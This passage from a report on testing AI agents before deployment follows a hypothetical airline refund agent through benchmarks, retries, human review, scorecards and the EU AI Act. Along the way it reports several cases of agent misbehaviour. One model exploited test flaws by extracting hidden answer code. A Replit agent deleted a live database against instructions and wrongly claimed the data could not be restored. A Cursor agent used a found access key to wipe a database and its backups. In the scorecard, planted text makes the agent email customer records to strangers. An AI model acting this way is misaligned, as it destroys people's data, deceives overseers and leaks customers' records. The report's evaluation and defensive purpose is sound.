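The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that a systematic error in these times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The growth rate of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

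Cheating can also affect a horizon. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs where the model exploited flaws in the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A company should count such runs as failures, because a customer would not get the work they asked for.

Success rates on real work can be much lower. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeed on 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

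*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the leading models in September. The ratios in the post imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the 26.7 hours is extrapolated from other benchmarks and is for stronger models than those in the companies' data. When Naam matched the models, the estimates were still 33 and 41 times as long as the internal horizons.

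Hong (2026) reports a similar problem in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, where six models attempted tasks from Epoch AI's own work and none met the standard that the organisation expects of employees. An airline should therefore measure success on its own refund requests instead of relying on a published horizon.

### Retrying after a failure

Retries help less than the first-attempt success rate suggests. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, examines results from Verdent, a programming agent that solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on its first attempt. If attempts were independent, it would have solved 98.6% within three attempts. It solved 81.2%, so the second and third attempts solved only about a fifth of the tasks that the first had failed.

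Yang's explanation is that a failed attempt stays in the conversation and misleads the agent when it tries again. In Yang's model, the first attempt succeeds with probability p₀ and each later attempt with a lower probability p₁. The chance of success within K attempts is then

1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹

Yang calculated the p₁ value of 11.3% from Verdent's result, so the formula's almost exact match with that result doesn't support the explanation.

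Another explanation is that some tasks are too hard for the agent however often it tries. Yang also reports results for USEagent, which started afresh on each attempt. It solved 33.2% of tasks on the first attempt and 49.5% within five, far below the 86.7% expected if the attempts were independent. Yang estimates that clearing the conversation would let Verdent solve 21% more tasks, but this assumes that fresh attempts are independent, so the real gain is probably much smaller.

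Clearing the conversation is still easy to try, but the refund agent would lose its record of what it had done, so it would have to check the payment records before trying again. It also needs to recognise that the first attempt failed, and a wrongly refused refund may look like a normal result until the customer complains.

### Automatic checks and human review

An automatic check can stop a wrong decision before it takes effect. Suppose a program compares each of the agent's 10,000 daily decisions with the booking and the airline's policy. It flags 80 of the 100 wrong decisions and mistakenly flags 2% of the 9,900 correct ones. Staff then have to review 278 decisions a day, of which 198 are correct.

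If the reviewers catch 90% of the wrong decisions they see, failures drop from 100 a day to 28. But about seven in ten flagged decisions are correct, so reviewers may start approving them without looking closely. If they catch only half of the wrong ones, 60 failures a day remain. The airline can measure how many wrong decisions reviewers catch by occasionally giving them decisions it knows are wrong.

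A check works best when it doesn't share the agent's weaknesses. If the agent misreads the refund policy, a second copy of the same model may make the same mistake, but a simple program that compares the refund with the ticket price won't.

Many companies already restrict their agents and rely on people to check them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 development teams and survey responses about 86 agents in use or in pilot projects. Of these agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. An agent with a 99% success rate per step has about a 90% chance of completing ten steps without an error, so a person checking its work then will, on average, have fewer errors to find than after 20 steps.

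Teams also told Pan and colleagues that they released agents to their own employees first, because mistakes did less harm there and supervision was easier. Two thirds of the agents could take minutes or longer to respond, which leaves time for checks. The study covers April to November 2025 and probably overrepresents people in the researchers' own networks. It describes the precautions teams take but doesn't measure how many failures those precautions prevent.

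### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that a programming agent from the company Replit had deleted a live database even though he had told it to make no changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent said the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored them. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would keep development databases separate from live ones.

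In April 2026, an agent in the programming tool Cursor deleted the database of a startup called PocketOS in nine seconds and then apologised, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the company's code. It used the key to reach the live database, then deleted the database and the backups.

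An agent that did this once in 10,000 tasks and completed all the others would have an average accuracy of 99.99%. A test of 3,000 tasks would miss the problem about three times in four. The problem might never appear in a test environment that lacks a live database or a forgotten access key.

Requirements for permissions would have been more useful in these cases than a higher accuracy target. A company can require that the agent be unable to delete live data or access backups. As with the payment service, it can test both requirements by sending the forbidden commands directly.

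### Minimum thresholds and total scores

A company can combine its measurements into a weighted total or set a minimum for each property. A total lets a strong result make up for a weak one. This makes sense for cost and speed, since an airline might accept a slower agent if it is cheaper. But high accuracy doesn't make up for sending customers' records to a stranger, so security needs its own minimum.

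Princeton University recommends setting thresholds according to the agent's use, with higher ones for a customer service agent that handles money than for an internal research assistant. It cites IEC 61508, an engineering standard that sets stricter limits on failure when the consequences are worse. A safety function that is rarely needed, such as an emergency shutdown, may fail up to one time in ten at the lowest of the standard's four levels, but must fail less than one time in 10,000 at the highest.

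Thresholds have drawbacks too. They treat agents just above and just below the line very differently, even when the difference is due to chance. With several thresholds, a good agent can easily miss one. If it has an independent 90% chance of passing each of six tests, it will pass all six only 53% of the time. Allowing retries makes this less likely but also helps unsuitable agents pass. An agent with a 5% chance of passing a test has a 14% chance of passing at least once in three independent tries.

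Larger tests reduce both problems. The company can use thresholds to exclude unsuitable agents and then a weighted total to choose among the rest.

### A scorecard for the refund agent

Suppose the airline's agent will handle 10,000 requests a day without review. It can pay refunds only to the card used for the booking, but it can send email to any address. The airline counts any payment of the wrong amount, or any disclosure of customer records, as a serious error. The results in this table are invented, and the bounds are one-sided 95% bounds.

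| Property | Test | Requirement | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 3,000 real requests, one run each | At least 98% | 98.8% (lower bound 98.4%) | Yes |
| Serious errors | The same 3,000 requests | Below 0.1% | None (upper bound 0.1%) | Yes |
| Consistency | 400 tasks, five runs each | pass^5 of at least 95% | 97.0% (lower bound 95.2%) | Yes |
| Robustness to wording | The same 400 tasks reworded, five runs each | Drop of at most 1 point | 0.4 points (upper bound 0.9) | Yes |
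| Robustness to tool faults | 300 refunds with a lost confirmation | Duplicate payments below 1% | None (upper bound 1%) | Yes |
| Security | 50 scenarios, 100 adaptive attempts each | No payment or disclosure to a stranger | Attackers succeeded in 7 scenarios | No |

The airline compares the bounds with its requirements, because an agent with a true accuracy below 98% could score 98.8% on a small test. The tests take 12,300 runs, which would cost about $23,000 at $1.84 each.

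If the airline converted each result to a percentage and averaged them, the agent would score about 97%. It would still be unfit for use, because attackers could obtain customers' records in seven of the 50 scenarios.

Suppose the logs show that in all seven cases, the agent emailed the records to an address in the planted text. The airline could replace the email tool with one that sends only to the address on the booking. It would then test the new tool directly by trying to send email to other addresses, and ask the testers to look for new attacks. It would also repeat some ordinary requests, since a few customers may have good reasons to use a different address.

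### Retesting after a change

The results apply only to the combination of model, scaffold and tools the airline tested, so the 3,000 clean trials don't carry over to a new model, even a more accurate one. The airline can decide in advance which tests to repeat after each kind of change.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | All |
| New tool or permission | Serious errors, tool faults and security |
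| New refund policy | Accuracy and serious errors, with a new answer key |
| New instructions for the agent | Accuracy, consistency, wording and security |
| No known change | A small set of tasks every week |

Pan and colleagues found that new models could break agents built around an older one, and some teams kept the old model running alongside the new one. The airline could do the same and give the new version only 1% of requests at first, which would be 100 requests a day, or 3,000 in a month. At a failure rate of 1.2%, about 36 customers would get a wrong decision in that month, compared with 3,600 if it handled every request.

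Regular audits of real decisions can detect unannounced changes. To have an 80% chance of noticing that the failure rate has doubled from 1.2% to 2.4%, the airline would need to check about 1,900 decisions from before the change and 1,900 from after it. Smaller audits can still find serious errors, but they will often miss a change of this size.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently on all three throughout their lifecycle.

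| Subject | What Article 15 requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The provider states the accuracy level and the measures used in the instructions for use |
| Robustness | The system is as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from contact with people or other systems |
| Cybersecurity | The system resists attempts by unauthorised people to change its use, outputs or performance |

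The article lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later training. The section on cybersecurity covers tampering with training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. Prompt injection, where planted text changes an agent's actions, would fall under the general requirement, though the section doesn't name it.

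Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds and no required number of runs per test. Consistent performance throughout the lifecycle also doesn't guarantee that repeated runs will agree, since an erratic agent could have the same average accuracy every month.

These rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU has amended the Act to postpone them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendments are now in force, and the obligations for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act start on 2 December 2027. The obligations for high-risk systems embedded in products start on 2 August 2028, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

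The delay is meant to give policymakers more time to prepare standards and guidelines, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for the standards, including one on accuracy and robustness and one on cybersecurity. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Some international standards already cover parts of the subject, such as ISO/IEC 24029-2, which describes how to use mathematical proofs to assess the robustness of neural networks.

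An agent that only handles airline refunds probably isn't high-risk, because Annex III doesn't list this use. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness are high-risk, so Article 15 could apply if the agent also decided which customers may pay in instalments.
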